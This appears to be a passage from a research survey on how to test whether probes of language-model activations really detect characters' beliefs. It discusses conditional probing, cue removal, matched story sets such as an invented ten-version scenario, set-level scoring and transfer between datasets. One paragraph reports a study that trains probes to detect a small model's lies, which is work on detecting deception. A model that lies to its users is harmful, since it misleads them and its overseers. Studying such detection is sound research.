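Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, offer a way to account for several cues at once. The usual comparison subtracts the performance of a baseline $B$, such as word embeddings, from the performance of the activations $\phi(X)$:

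$$\text{Perf}(\phi(X)) - \text{Perf}(B)$$

This can mislead if the two contain different information. Imagine activations that encode parts of speech only for words whose tag is ambiguous. They would do worse than the embeddings, since most words aren't ambiguous, and the difference would be negative although the activations contain exactly what the embeddings lack. Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

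$$\text{Perf}([B;\,\phi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B;\,\mathbf{0}])$$

The brackets mean the vectors are joined end to end, and $\mathbf{0}$ is a vector of zeros that fills the empty space. The result measures how much the activations add to what the baseline provides.

Conditional probing helped with the question that selectivity had left open about ELMo. The usual comparison gave 0.20 bits for parts of speech in the first layer and 0.16 in the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer still scored slightly higher, but about half of the original difference had come from how well each layer preserved the word's identity. In RoBERTa, a later model, the only part-of-speech information that faded in the deeper layers was what the embeddings already provided.

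For belief probes, $B$ could be a list of cues, such as the verb, the template and the order of the two locations. If adding the activations to this list did not improve prediction, the probe's accuracy would be no reason to think that the model represents beliefs. Even a large improvement would not show that it does, because the list might be incomplete, or the activations might encode one of the cues more accurately than the researchers had coded it.

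The result for Noor depends on the choice of $B$. If $B$ contains her two cues only as separate features, a linear probe on $B$ performs at chance, so any feature that combines the cues, meaningful or not, counts as a contribution of the activations. If $B$ also includes the product of the cues, the probe predicts the protagonist label exactly from $B$, so adding the activations cannot improve the prediction.

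### Removing the cue

Instead of giving the cue to both probes, researchers can take it out of the activations. They train a probe to detect the cue, which yields a direction $w$, and subtract the part of each activation $h$ that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Other directions may still carry the cue, so iterative nullspace projection trains a new cue probe on what remains and repeats the subtraction. Barez and colleagues describe it as a way to test whether a model's output depends on a property. Researchers can also use it before training a belief probe, to test whether the belief label is decodable without the cue.

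Whether or not the belief probe still works after the cue is subtracted, the result has more than one explanation. If the probe still works, the subtraction may have left traces of the cue, a risk that Barez and colleagues point out, or the probe may have switched to a different cue. If its accuracy drops sharply, the probe may have depended on the cue, but the subtraction may also have removed information about the belief. This is likely when the cue and the belief occur together in the training data. For example, a probe trained to detect "thinks" on stories where the word nearly always accompanies a false belief will partly learn the direction for false beliefs. It would be safer to learn the cue's direction from other texts, in which the verb is unrelated to whether anyone is mistaken.

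Subtracting the two cues in Noor's items, "does not see" and the milk named in the statement, would leave the protagonist label as decodable as before. Across her four items, the combination of the cues is uncorrelated with either cue alone, so a direction that encodes the combination can remain after the subtraction whether or not it represents what Noor believes.

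## What matched and counterfactual stories show

In Noor's four items, the cues determine what she believes, so analyzing those items alone can't separate the cues from the belief. Researchers need new stories that change either what a character believes or a suspected cue, but not both. If a probe detects beliefs, its score should move when the belief changes and stay roughly the same when only the cue changes.

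A probe has to pass both tests, because one whose output stays the same when the wording changes may also be insensitive to belief, and a change in output when the belief changes may be a response to the words that changed it. No edit can fully separate belief from wording, since a reader can't infer a different belief unless the text is different. Rivière and colleagues come close by keeping the story the same and changing only whose belief the last sentence is about. For example, if David didn't see Marta move an object, replacing his name with hers in that sentence changes the right answer but not the events.

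### Twelve scenarios in sixteen versions

The 192 stories behind the results on "thinks" are a good model for this kind of design. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, wrote 12 scenarios in which one character puts an object somewhere and another character moves it. Each scenario has 16 versions, which combine four choices:

- whether the character sees the move
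- whether the last sentence says what the character "thinks" or where the character "goes to get" the object
- whether the story mentions the original or the current location first
- whether it mentions the original or the current location last

Every passage also mentions each location twice. In one, Sean puts a book in a box and picks up a sweater from a basket, which adds a mention of the basket before Anna moves the book there. Sean leaves the room and comes back in both the true-belief and false-belief versions, so his exit doesn't distinguish them either.

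Within a scenario, each combination of the last three choices appears in two stories, one with a character who saw the move and one with a character who didn't, for 96 pairs in total. A rule that uses only those three choices must give the same answer to both stories in a pair, but the correct answers differ, so its accuracy can't exceed 50%.

| Rule | Accuracy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Always name the original location | 50% | Half of the characters miss the move |
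| Name the location mentioned first | 50% | It is equally often the original one in both kinds of story |
| Name the location mentioned last | 50% | The same |
| Name the location mentioned more often | No answer | Each location appears twice |
| Name the original location after "thinks", otherwise the current one | 50% | "Thinks" is equally common in both kinds of story |
| Name the original location after "while he is away", the current one after "watches" | Up to 100% | These words reveal whether the character saw the move |
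| Name the original location if the character leaves before the move | Up to 100% | The order of these events determines what the character saw |

The precautions about order were worthwhile because GPT-3 was more likely to name the original location when the story mentioned it first, by 1.32 log-odds. The original location came first equally often in true-belief and false-belief stories, so this effect couldn't be mistaken for sensitivity to what the character knew.

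The last two rows of the table matter most for probes that only classify stories as true-belief or false-belief, because such a probe could succeed just by detecting "watches". Adding statements such as "The book is in the box" and using the protagonist label would make that cue insufficient on its own, but a probe could still combine it with the location in the statement, as in BigToM.

The battery is also small for training a probe. The 16 versions of a scenario are so alike that they provide much less information than 16 independent stories. If a probe got half of the 12 scenarios completely right, the standard error on that 50% score would be about 14 percentage points.

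### BigToM's irrelevant events

BigToM includes a control that could expose the combined cue, but the probing studies have made little use of it. For every template, GPT-4 also wrote an event that doesn't affect the object. In one story, Mei spots a promising oyster while diving for pearls. In the ordinary condition, an octopus opens the oyster and reveals that it's empty. In the control, a school of bright fish swims past, and Mei either sees the fish or doesn't notice them. Gandhi and colleagues included this condition to control for the effects of context on a model's answers.

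In the control, Mei thinks the oyster contains a pearl whether or not she notices the fish, and nothing in the story contradicts her. This breaks the link between "does not notice" and a false belief, which a probe could otherwise use as a cue.

Suppose a probe trained on the ordinary stories labels a statement "true" in two cases: when the character sees something and the statement names the changed state, and when the character misses something and the statement names the original state. It would be right on every ordinary story. On the control stories, it would be right whenever Mei misses the fish and wrong whenever she sees them. The pattern would reverse if the probe identified the changed state as the last one mentioned, because the control story mentions only the original state. Either way it would average 50%, whereas a probe that tracks belief would get both versions right.

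This is a simple test of the shortcut that BigToM's ordinary items allow. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, and Bortoletto and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the ordinary forward-belief stories, so their reported accuracies don't include this test.

The control would not distinguish a belief probe from one that tracks a mismatch between belief and reality, since none of these stories contains such a mismatch. A probe that had learned only the facts would also pass. Researchers therefore need to report results on the control alongside those on the ordinary false-belief stories.

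Researchers should also keep the control stories out of the training set, because these stories contain an easy cue of their own. The false statement describes a change that never happened, so a model could reject it just because it doesn't match the text. In one control story, a baker named Naveen listens to a street musician, and the wrong answer is that a power outage has cooled his oven, although the story mentions no outage. This cue may partly explain why GPT-3.5 answered both versions correctly for 98% of the control stories but only 53% of the ordinary ones.

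### One scenario in ten versions

The invented set below extends the same idea to more ways of forming a belief. The first nine versions begin "Hana puts her medal in a tin beside an empty jug."

| Version | How the story continues | Location according to Hana | Real location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches | Kofi moves the medal to the jug. Hana watches him. | jug | jug |
| Misses | Kofi moves the medal to the jug. Hana does not see him. | tin | jug |
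| Away | While Hana is in the garden, Kofi moves the medal to the jug. | tin | jug |
| Told | Kofi moves the medal to the jug. Hana does not see him, but he tells her. | jug | jug |
| Infers | Kofi moves the medal to the jug. Hana does not see him, but later she shakes the tin, which is silent, and the jug, which rattles. | jug | jug |
| Cat | Kofi moves the medal to the jug. Hana watches him but does not see the cat. | jug | jug |
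| Clear glass | Kofi moves the medal to the jug. Hana does not see him, but the jug is clear glass and she is looking at it now. | jug | jug |
| Clock | Kofi winds the clock. Hana watches him. | tin | tin |
| Lie | Kofi leaves the medal alone but tells Hana, who trusts him, that he has moved it to the jug. | jug | tin |
| Photograph | A camera on a timer photographs the medal in a tin beside an empty jug. Kofi then moves the medal to the jug. | none (the photograph shows the tin) | jug |

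Each version has two possible endings, "The medal is in the tin" and "The medal is in the jug", which makes 20 items. The protagonist label is "true" if the statement matches the location in the third column, and the oracle label is "true" if it matches the location in the last column. The photograph version has no protagonist label because Hana isn't in it.

The clear-glass version resembles Ullman's altered stories, but it also tells the reader that Hana is looking at the jug. Gandhi and colleagues found that GPT-4 stopped making mistakes about transparent containers when the story said that the character could see through the container. They concluded that GPT-4 had misjudged what the character could see, not what the character would believe after seeing it. Without the clause about Hana looking at the jug, a failure on the clear-glass version would be hard to interpret because it could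 come from either kind of mistake.

We can train a probe on other scenarios, with stories like BigToM's, and apply it to this set unchanged. The next table gives the location the probe should favour under each of the three views. For the view that probes rely on surface cues, the example is a simple probe that favours the tin if the story contains "not" and the jug otherwise.

| Version | Probe detects beliefs | Probe detects "not" | Probe detects a mismatch with reality |
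|---|---|---|---|
| Watches | jug | jug | jug |
| Misses | tin | tin | tin |
| Away | tin | jug | tin |
| Told | jug | tin | jug |
| Infers | jug | tin | jug |
| Cat | jug | tin | jug |
| Clear glass | jug | tin | jug |
| Clock | tin | jug | tin |
| Lie | jug | jug | tin or jug |
| Photograph | jug, or no consistent answer | jug | tin |
| Correct according to Hana | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 8 or 9 of 9 |

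The "not" probe is right about the two versions that resemble its training stories, and it gets the lie version right by luck. A probe that detected any sign that Hana missed the move, including her being in the garden, would also get the away and cat versions right, but it would still fail when she learns of the move some other way.

The mismatch probe is harder to identify because it gives the same output as the belief probe on nearly everything that involves Hana. If it detects only records that have gone out of date, it should fail on the lie, since what Hana believes at the end was never true. If it detects anything that a text sets apart from reality, it should classify the lie correctly too, and only the photograph can then distinguish it from a belief probe. A belief probe should not follow the photograph, because the only person in that story is Kofi, who knows the medal is in the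 jug.

Three versions of the story give Hana the same true belief, one by sight, one by hearsay and one by inference. The reason for including all three comes from a debate about whether chimpanzees attribute mental states or merely respond to behaviour. Any animal that attributes mental states presumably does so from what it can observe, so a single experiment can't settle the question. Trott and colleagues' 2022 paper endorses the philosopher Marta Halina's suggestion to vary the observable signs. If an animal treats closed eyes, a turned head and an opaque barrier alike, the simplest explanation may be that it groups them as ways of not seeing.

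The same reasoning applies to a probe that gives the same output whether a character hears a noise, is told something or glimpses it. GPT-4's labels for BigToM's 200 templates identify seven ways in which characters perceive things, including hearing, smelling and reading. A probe trained only on stories about seeing could be tested on the other kinds.

### How much a probe responds to each change

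Accuracy can conceal a partial reliance on a cue. Four of Hana's versions allow a more direct measurement, because they combine each of her two beliefs with the presence or absence of "not". Let $f$ be the probe's score for the statement "The medal is in the jug", with positive scores meaning "true". The effects of the belief and of the word are

$$E_{\text{belief}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(f_{\text{watches}} - f_{\text{away}}) + (f_{\text{cat}} - f_{\text{misses}})\right]$$

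$$E_{\text{not}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(f_{\text{watches}} - f_{\text{cat}}) + (f_{\text{away}} - f_{\text{misses}})\right]$$

Each difference in the top line compares two stories that both contain "not" or both lack it, but that differ in what Hana believes. Each difference in the bottom line compares two stories in which she believes the same thing.

Suppose the scores are 3 for watches, 1 for cat, −1 for away and −3 for misses. The probe classifies all four stories correctly, but the belief moves its score by 4 and the word "not" moves it by 2. A table of accuracies would not show the effect of "not", yet a few more negations might push a story's score over the boundary. A probe that responded only to "not" would have a belief effect of zero.

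These comparisons are reliable only if the edits introduce no other differences. Putting Hana in the garden removes "not" but adds a mention of the garden, and the told, inferred and clear-glass versions are all longer than the basic false-belief story. In all three, "does not see him" is followed by "but", and Hana is right. A probe could learn that "but" cancels "not". To rule this out, one could add a version in which Hana does not see Kofi but he tells her about the weather, so she still thinks the medal is in the tin.

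That version would introduce a cue of its own, and nobody can balance every feature of a text. Balancing the listed cues doesn't control for the unlisted ones. Still, each time a probe keeps working after another unrelated edit, any shortcut that explains its success has to be more complicated. At some point, a representation of belief becomes the simpler explanation.

### Who writes the stories and who checks the labels

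Researchers need many such sets to test a probe, and more to train one. Writing them by hand is slow, but the work can be given to someone who doesn't know the hypothesis, which reduces the risk of the writer unconsciously phrasing the false-belief stories differently. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote all forty tasks for Michal Kosinski's false-belief tests.

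A program can write many stories and work out their labels itself. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ExploreToM, which builds stories from actions such as entering a room, moving an object or telling somebody something. Each action has coded effects on the world and on the beliefs of everyone who witnesses it. The program tracks these effects through the story, so the answers never depend on a language model's judgement.

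Two of its features would suit matched stories especially well. One adds a secret observer to an event, and the other makes someone who is present miss the event, for instance because they are distracted by a phone. With either feature, a researcher could change one character's belief while keeping the event and everyone's whereabouts the same.

Generating such stories at random would produce a poor dataset. When Sclar and colleagues randomly generated stories in which characters only entered, left and moved objects, all the characters would have given the same answer to between 91% and 95% of the questions. Whoever moved an object last knows where it is, so when all the characters agree about its location, they are usually right. A probe trained on these stories could therefore score well on the protagonist label after learning little more than the oracle label. ExploreToM can identify the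 questions that characters would answer differently, so they are easy to select.

Sclar and colleagues instead used a search that favours stories a given model gets wrong. This produces a hard benchmark but complicates probing, because the model may be failing for reasons unrelated to beliefs. Llama-3.1-70B correctly answered 49% of the questions on which characters would differ but only 31% of those on which they would agree, so it was often failing to track the events. If a probe failed on these stories, we could not tell whether the model had failed to represent the belief or the events. The 768 extra passages that Rivière and colleagues wrote, which ask only who moved an object and where it was, would help distinguish these explanations.

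The program's output is stilted, so a language model can rewrite it as ordinary prose, one action at a time. Another model then checks that every belief still holds, and the system discards rewrites that fail. Only 41% of the stories passed in a single attempt. The rewritten stories were 12 points easier, partly because some now stated what a character believed. The check may have made this more common, since a story that states a belief is less likely to seem ambiguous. In a probing study, such statements would bring back the mental-state verbs that the design was supposed to control.

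| Stories | Source of the labels | How the researchers checked them |
|---|---|---|
| The 192-story battery | The design of the story | 613 people completed one story each, and 82.7% gave the intended answer |
| BigToM | The template that GPT-4 filled in | Two of the authors reviewed 100 templates, and 200 people rated the quality of a sample |
| ExploreToM, program output | The program | Human answers agreed with 99% of labels, for 100 questions on 12 stories |
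| ExploreToM, rewritten | The program, before rewriting | A language model checked each step, and human answers agreed with 89% of labels, for 100 questions on 12 stories |

A rating shows that a story reads well, but to check that its label is right, someone has to answer the question without seeing the label. The 82.7% for the battery excludes people who failed questions about where the object was. Among everyone who named one of the two locations, the figure was 73.1%. Some of the errors must come from careless reading, but a few of the stories may also be less clear than intended.

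Errors in model-written stories can give a probe the wrong labels. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 made a mistake about whether the character was aware of the change in 1% to 2% of cases, which could reverse the protagonist label. One of their printed examples also has a doubtful answer. A neighbour replaces Azola's parcel, which contained a book, with one that contains a scarf. Azola then retrieves "the original package with the book", and the answer marked as correct is that she believes the package contains a scarf. Whether that answer is right depends on which package the question is about.

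Researchers also make such mistakes when they edit stories. In explaining their "In the end" prompt, Bortoletto and colleagues say that if Noor does not witness the swap, she will believe that the pitcher contains almond milk. She would believe this if she had witnessed the swap. The error may be only a slip in the explanation, but writing out the expected labels for every version, as in Hana's table, makes such errors easier to notice.

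Some counterfactuals change the statement instead of the story. *DialToM* (2026), a benchmark based on conversations, prompts a model to write a mental state that is "obviously not true at all" given the dialogue. This is a reasonable way to write wrong answers for a quiz, but it is less suited to a probe because the false statements may sound false even without the dialogue, and each appears only with a dialogue that makes it false. In the stories about Noor and Hana, the same statement is true in one version and false in another, so a probe can't infer the protagonist label from the statement's wording alone.

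When one model writes thousands of stories, it may favour certain phrases for characters who are about to be mistaken, and a balanced template won't remove this difference in style. Gandhi and colleagues had Claude-2 fill in 30 more templates, and GPT-4 scored 86% both on these and on its own stories. This suggests that GPT-4 didn't benefit from having written the test. It doesn't show that a probe would be unaffected by style, since both models filled in the same template and nobody trained a probe on either set for comparison.

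### Scoring a set as a whole

Averaging results across matched stories removes much of their value. In six of the nine versions that include Hana, she thinks the medal is in the jug, so a probe that always favoured the jug would score 67% without using the story. A probe for outdated records would score 89%.

It is better to count a set as correct only if the probe is right about every version and both statements. The probe that always favours the jug then scores zero. Gandhi and colleagues use a similar rule for models' answers, giving credit for a false-belief story only if the model also gets its true-belief version right. Kouwenhoven and colleagues likewise argue that both kinds of story should count.

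Zhu and colleagues apply the rule to Mistral's answers but report their probes' accuracy item by item. This leaves a lot open. If a probe's accuracy on single items is $a$ and each set has $k$ items, the share of sets it gets completely right lies somewhere between

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - k(1 - a)\right) \quad \text{and} \quad a.$$

For a given accuracy, the share of matched sets in which a probe gets every item right is lowest when its errors are spread over as many sets as possible and highest when they are concentrated in a few. A protagonist probe with 78.3% accuracy on BigToM, where each story has four items, could be right about all four for anywhere between 13% and 78% of the stories. If its errors were independent, the figure would be about 38%. Average accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish a probe that gets every item right for most stories from one that gets an item wrong in nearly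 every story.

To calculate the real figure, researchers have to keep all versions of a story together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, many of the test sets would be incomplete.

Scoring by set is demanding, and label errors make it more so. If each version had an 11% chance of a wrong label, as the human check of ExploreToM's rewritten stories might suggest, all nine labels would be right in only about 35% of sets. Even a perfect belief probe could score no higher than that, except by luck. With the 1% disagreement on the program's own output, the limit would be about 91%. Researchers should therefore have people answer every version in at least some sets. The battery's participants each read only one story, so their data can't provide a human score for whole sets.

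A low set score also doesn't show why a probe failed. A probe that fails only on the lie and one that fails whenever the story contains "not" have different problems, but both would score zero. Accuracy on each version distinguishes them, so it should be reported next to the set score. The photograph result should go on a separate line, because that version has no protagonist label and a probe's following the photograph would count against the claim that it detects beliefs.

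## Whether probes transfer to other datasets

Matched stories can only rule out cues that somebody has thought of. Researchers can also train a probe on one dataset and test it, with no further training, on a dataset that other people wrote in a different way. A probe that relies on a quirk of the first dataset should do badly on the second, even if nobody has identified the quirk. Researchers usually present the results in a transfer table, with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. The cells on the diagonal give the ordinary held-out scores, and the other cells show how well each probe transfers.

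Transfer is a stricter test when the datasets differ more. New stories from the same template change the names and objects but keep the template's cues. A new task based on the same stories changes little besides the question. A different dataset also changes the template, and a different medium or language changes nearly everything except the mental state.

### Belief probes so far

Most scores for belief probes come from the least demanding of these tests. *CARD* (2026) trains probes for belief, intent and knowledge in vision-language models. It divides 444 scenarios into two halves and carefully uses only one to train the probes and choose attention heads. But the other half has the same three protagonists (two lever operators and a traveller) in the same kind of scenario.

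The evidence on transfer to new tasks with the same stories comes from steering. Zhu and colleagues took the joint direction from BigToM's forward-belief task and added it to the activations while the model did two other tasks. In forward action, the model has to predict what the protagonist will do, given what she perceived. In backward belief, it has to infer what she believed from what she did. Bortoletto and colleagues did the same with their steering vectors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after steering.

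| Model | Task | True belief | False belief | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Forward action | 92 → 90 | 30 → 40 | 26 → 33 |
| Mistral-7B | Backward belief | 91 → 73 | 22 → 38 | 16 → 22 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Forward action | 77 → 75 | 48 → 57 | 31 → 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Backward belief | 64 → 57 | 50 → 57 | 29 → 28 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | Forward action | 78 → 80 | 51 → 71 | 38 → 54 |
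| Llama-2-13B-chat | Backward belief | 72 → 97 | 48 → 94 | 31 → 87 |
| Llama-2-70B | Forward action | 93 → 94 | 52 → 80 | 48 → 73 |
| Llama-2-70B | Backward belief | 73 → 94 | 53 → 92 | 32 → 83 |

For Mistral's forward-action task, the transferred direction worked about as well as one trained on that task, which raised the last figure to 31%. *Agentic Large Language Models* takes this kind of transfer as a sign that the represented beliefs are causally important for behaviour.

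For Mistral and DeepSeek, the transfer could instead come from a bias towards the original state, which might also explain DeepSeek's forward-belief results. Such a bias would favour the right answer to the false-belief version in all three tasks, because that answer fits the original state. In the backward-belief task, Mistral lost 18 points on true beliefs and gained 16 on false ones.

That explanation doesn't work for the Llama models, which improved on both versions. However, if the positive completion used to build a vector was always the right answer, the vector may partly encode "right answer" and would then help with any question in the same format. Applying the vector to questions that aren't about beliefs would test this.

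Even without these problems, steering wouldn't replace testing a probe on the new task. A probe works on a new task only if the activations along its direction already vary with the label when the model reads the new text. Steering adds the direction to the activations whether or not the model would have used it on that text.

### From BigToM to ToMi

Zhu and colleagues also used ToMi, in addition to BigToM, and turned its questions into statements about what a character will do. In one story, Evelyn leaves the cellar, Owen moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope, and the text ends "Look for the belt in the bathtub". The researchers trained new probes on these items and again found that most heads predicted the oracle label and a few in the middle layers predicted the protagonist label.

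In Mistral, the heads that gave accurate probes on one dataset tended to do so on the other, with a correlation of 0.86 between their accuracies for the joint label. This doesn't show that a probe trained on one dataset would work on the other, because a head that carries a lot of information about the text in general would give accurate probes on both, even if the two probes used different directions. The directions were only moderately similar across the two datasets, and less similar than the directions for BigToM's different tasks.

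Zhu and colleagues then used the BigToM direction, unchanged, for steering on ToMi. Mistral's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 71.0% on false-belief questions and from 66.0% to 67.9% on all questions. Random directions slightly lowered both. The overall gain is about a quarter of the false-belief gain. If false-belief questions make up about a quarter of the test, accuracy on the rest didn't change, but if they make up more, accuracy on the rest fell, as you'd expect if steering biased the model towards the original location. The paper doesn't report true-belief accuracy separately, so it isn't clear which happened.

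Li and colleagues likewise repeated their probing experiments on MMToM-QA, a dataset of more realistic videos with text, to check that their method generalised. Training new probes on a second dataset shows that the label can be decoded there too. It can't reveal whether a probe relies on a cue specific to its dataset, because the new probe can learn whatever cue the second dataset contains.

No study appears to have trained a belief probe on BigToM and tested it, without retraining, on ToMi, FANToM or the battery of 192 stories about moved objects, though an obscure one may exist. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Bortoletto and colleagues report such a test. The closest result is probably from Steele and colleagues, whose probes, on texts that all shared a template, transferred weakly from one kind of context, such as beliefs, to others.

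| Step | What researchers have done with beliefs | What they carried over unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| New stories, same template | Held-out BigToM stories; *CARD* | The probe |
| New task, same stories | Forward belief to forward action and backward belief | A steering direction |
| New dataset | BigToM to ToMi | A steering direction |
| New medium | Similar experiments on video and text | The method only |

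The gap matters because systems trained on theory-of-mind datasets have failed to transfer to other datasets before. For example, Sarangi and Salam's model improved on its training datasets but not on OpenToM.

### Parts of the model shared between tasks

*On Emergent Social World Models* examines the related question of whether the parts of a model that matter for theory of mind also matter for pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words). Across 48 open models, accuracy on 22 theory-of-mind datasets correlated with accuracy on 16 pragmatic ones ($r = 0.68$). Theory-of-mind accuracy predicted pragmatic accuracy better than accuracy on a grammar test did, even after accounting for model size and type, which suggests that the correlation does not only reflect some models being better at everything.

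In 20 of the models, the researchers then selected the units (the individual numbers in each layer's output) that responded most differently to theory-of-mind items and control items, up to 1% of all units. Setting these units to zero lowered performance on other datasets for both theory of mind and pragmatics, but only slightly more than zeroing the same number of the least responsive units. In their statistical model, the drop was 0.24 for theory of mind and 0.30 for pragmatics, each 0.07 larger than the drop from zeroing the least responsive units. So zeroing those units would have produced roughly 70% to 80% of each drop anyway.

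They had also predicted a larger effect on pragmatics than on grammar. The estimate was in the predicted direction, but its credible interval ran from −0.20 to 0.48, so the damage may not be specific to social reasoning. Of the eight ways they selected units, only three gave all the predicted effects on theory of mind and pragmatics. Two of these used false-belief stories. The third used stories about economic games, with the same story in the theory-of-mind and control items. In one story, Nora wants to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes the offer to 1 euro. The theory-of-mind item asks what Ben believes, and the control item asks how much money he will have. Surprisingly, selecting units with items about communicative intent, which seem the closest to pragmatics, didn't give all the effects.

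This is a more ambitious kind of transfer than any in the belief-probing studies, because the units were identified using one set of items and the effects appeared on many others. But it concerns which units matter, not what they represent. For example, a unit could help with both abilities by distinguishing between characters, without carrying any information about what they believe.

### Success through a shared cue

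Researchers have tested transfer much more thoroughly for truth probes, which predict whether a statement is true, than for theory-of-mind probes. The results show how both successful and failed transfer can mislead.

The transfer results that look most impressive are in *Rift* (2026), which studies deception in a small Qwen model. The researchers collected honest answers and lies on 12 facts each in geography, science and history, then trained a probe on one subject and tested it on the others. Every transfer test had a perfect AUROC of 1.0, where 0.5 is chance. But they warn that the probe may have learned the surface structure that the lies had in common, and the format doesn't change with the subject. The score for one pair of subjects was at least 0.965 at every layer they tried, which makes a simple cue more plausible.

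BigToM and ToMi both usually mention an object's original state before its new one, so a probe that combined this order with a sign that the character missed the change might transfer between them. The 192-story battery would be a better test for this cue because it balances which location the stories mention first.

A text-only baseline can help identify a shared cue. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which tests probes for correctness, reports results for a classifier trained on weighted word counts alongside its transfer table. If such a classifier, trained on one belief dataset, also does well on another, the two datasets share vocabulary that predicts the label. A classifier trained and tested on the second dataset wouldn't show this, because it might rely on different words.

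The same study has a convenient summary of a transfer table. The margin of a probe is its accuracy minus the accuracy from always guessing the test dataset's most common label, and retention is

$$\frac{\text{average margin off the diagonal}}{\text{average margin on the diagonal}}.$$

For a Llama model, probes beat guessing the most common label by 18.9 points within datasets and 15.2 points between them, a retention of about 80%. For Gemma, retention was −54%, so transferred probes did worse than guessing. Good scores within a dataset therefore don't guarantee even slightly useful transfer to another.

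### Failure without a missing representation

A probe can also fail to transfer even when the model represents the property in both datasets. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained a probe for correct answers only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Probes trained and tested on each of those datasets scored between 0.61 and 0.96, so the information was usually there, but the transferred probe was reading it in the wrong direction. A poor transfer score therefore means little without the score of a probe trained on the target dataset.

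Sometimes a probe is less accurate on a new dataset only because its threshold is wrong, as can happen when a change of wording shifts the scores. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) applied truth probes to models playing historical figures such as Darwin, and chat formatting shifted all the scores. They therefore rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1, and compared differences on that scale. A transfer table for belief probes should similarly report a ranking score, which doesn't depend on the threshold, next to accuracy.

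The target dataset may also just contain less information. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring a probe against a floor, the score achievable from some simpler part of the input, and a ceiling, the score achievable from all of it:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A probe's score can fall on new data without the representation being worse, because the ceiling on that score can fall too. In one experiment, small models estimated an effect from several noisy studies. When the data changed, a probe's score for a quantity needed for the estimate fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it. For stories, human accuracy could serve as a rough ceiling, since a probe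 can't be expected to find a belief that readers can't infer.

Transfer can also work in only one direction. *How Much is Left?* (2026) used probes to predict how many more tokens a model would write. When the training data was natural language, the probe beat a constant guess on a different dataset in 29 of 44 cases. With synthetic training data, it did so in only 2 of 28. This is a reason to worry about belief probes, even though the task isn't about minds, because nearly all their training stories follow a template. A transfer table also needs to cover both directions, because a probe trained on ToMi could fail on BigToM even if one trained on BigToM worked on ToMi.

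### Scores below chance

A ranking score far below 0.5 is more informative than one near 0.5, because it means the probe detects something that varies with the label in the new dataset, but with the opposite sign.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were nearly perfect on ordinary statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, they scored about 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. The probes in these layers had presumably learned to detect whether the city and country belong together, which makes an ordinary statement true but a negated one false.

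In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along a direction that reverses with negation and how much lay along one that doesn't. The shares were about 38% and 10% at layer 7 and equal at layer 12. Deeper in the model, the direction unaffected by negation had the larger share. Testing only layer 7 would have led a researcher to conclude that the model had no general representation of truth. The difference between layers would also have been missed if only the ordinary statements had been tested.

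Belief probes could fail in the same way. A probe trained only on true-belief stories could learn what is true in the story instead of what the character believes, and would then be wrong about every false belief in a new dataset. Below-chance accuracy within BigToM may instead come from how the items were split, but that can't explain a low score on a separate dataset.

A probe can also transfer to another dataset with its labels reversed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained truth probes on Llama-3.3-70B with several kinds of statement, including definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind, and probes trained on one of those five kinds transferred well to the others. They also built a set in which the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement violates the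 user's expectation and counts as a lie. A probe trained on that set scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds, so it would score about 0.72 with its sign reversed. It had therefore learned a good deal about ordinary truth, but from labels that counted true statements as lies.

Ying and colleagues compared the probes' directions as well. The usual measure of similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions, explained 56% of the variation in transfer scores. A version that gives more weight to dimensions in which the test activations vary explained 98%:

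$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes' weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in the test dataset. The "moderate similarity" between the BigToM and ToMi directions therefore does not reliably predict whether the probes would transfer.

They also found that directions specific to one kind of truth steered the model better than the general direction, which slightly reduced its performance. So a direction may make a poor probe even if it steers the model well on several tasks, and vice versa.

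### Training on several datasets

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets together, it did well on each of them, including the one with reversed labels. They conclude that a general direction exists and that the single-dataset probes had failed to find it.

That conclusion is stronger than the result alone supports, because the probe had seen examples from every dataset it was tested on. Imagine three belief datasets, each with its own cue, and let $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ be perpendicular directions that encode those cues. If each cue varies only in its own dataset, the probe

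$$w = c_1 + c_2 + c_3$$

ranks the items in each dataset as well as a specialised probe would. It has learned three shortcuts and nothing general, and it would fail on a fourth dataset.

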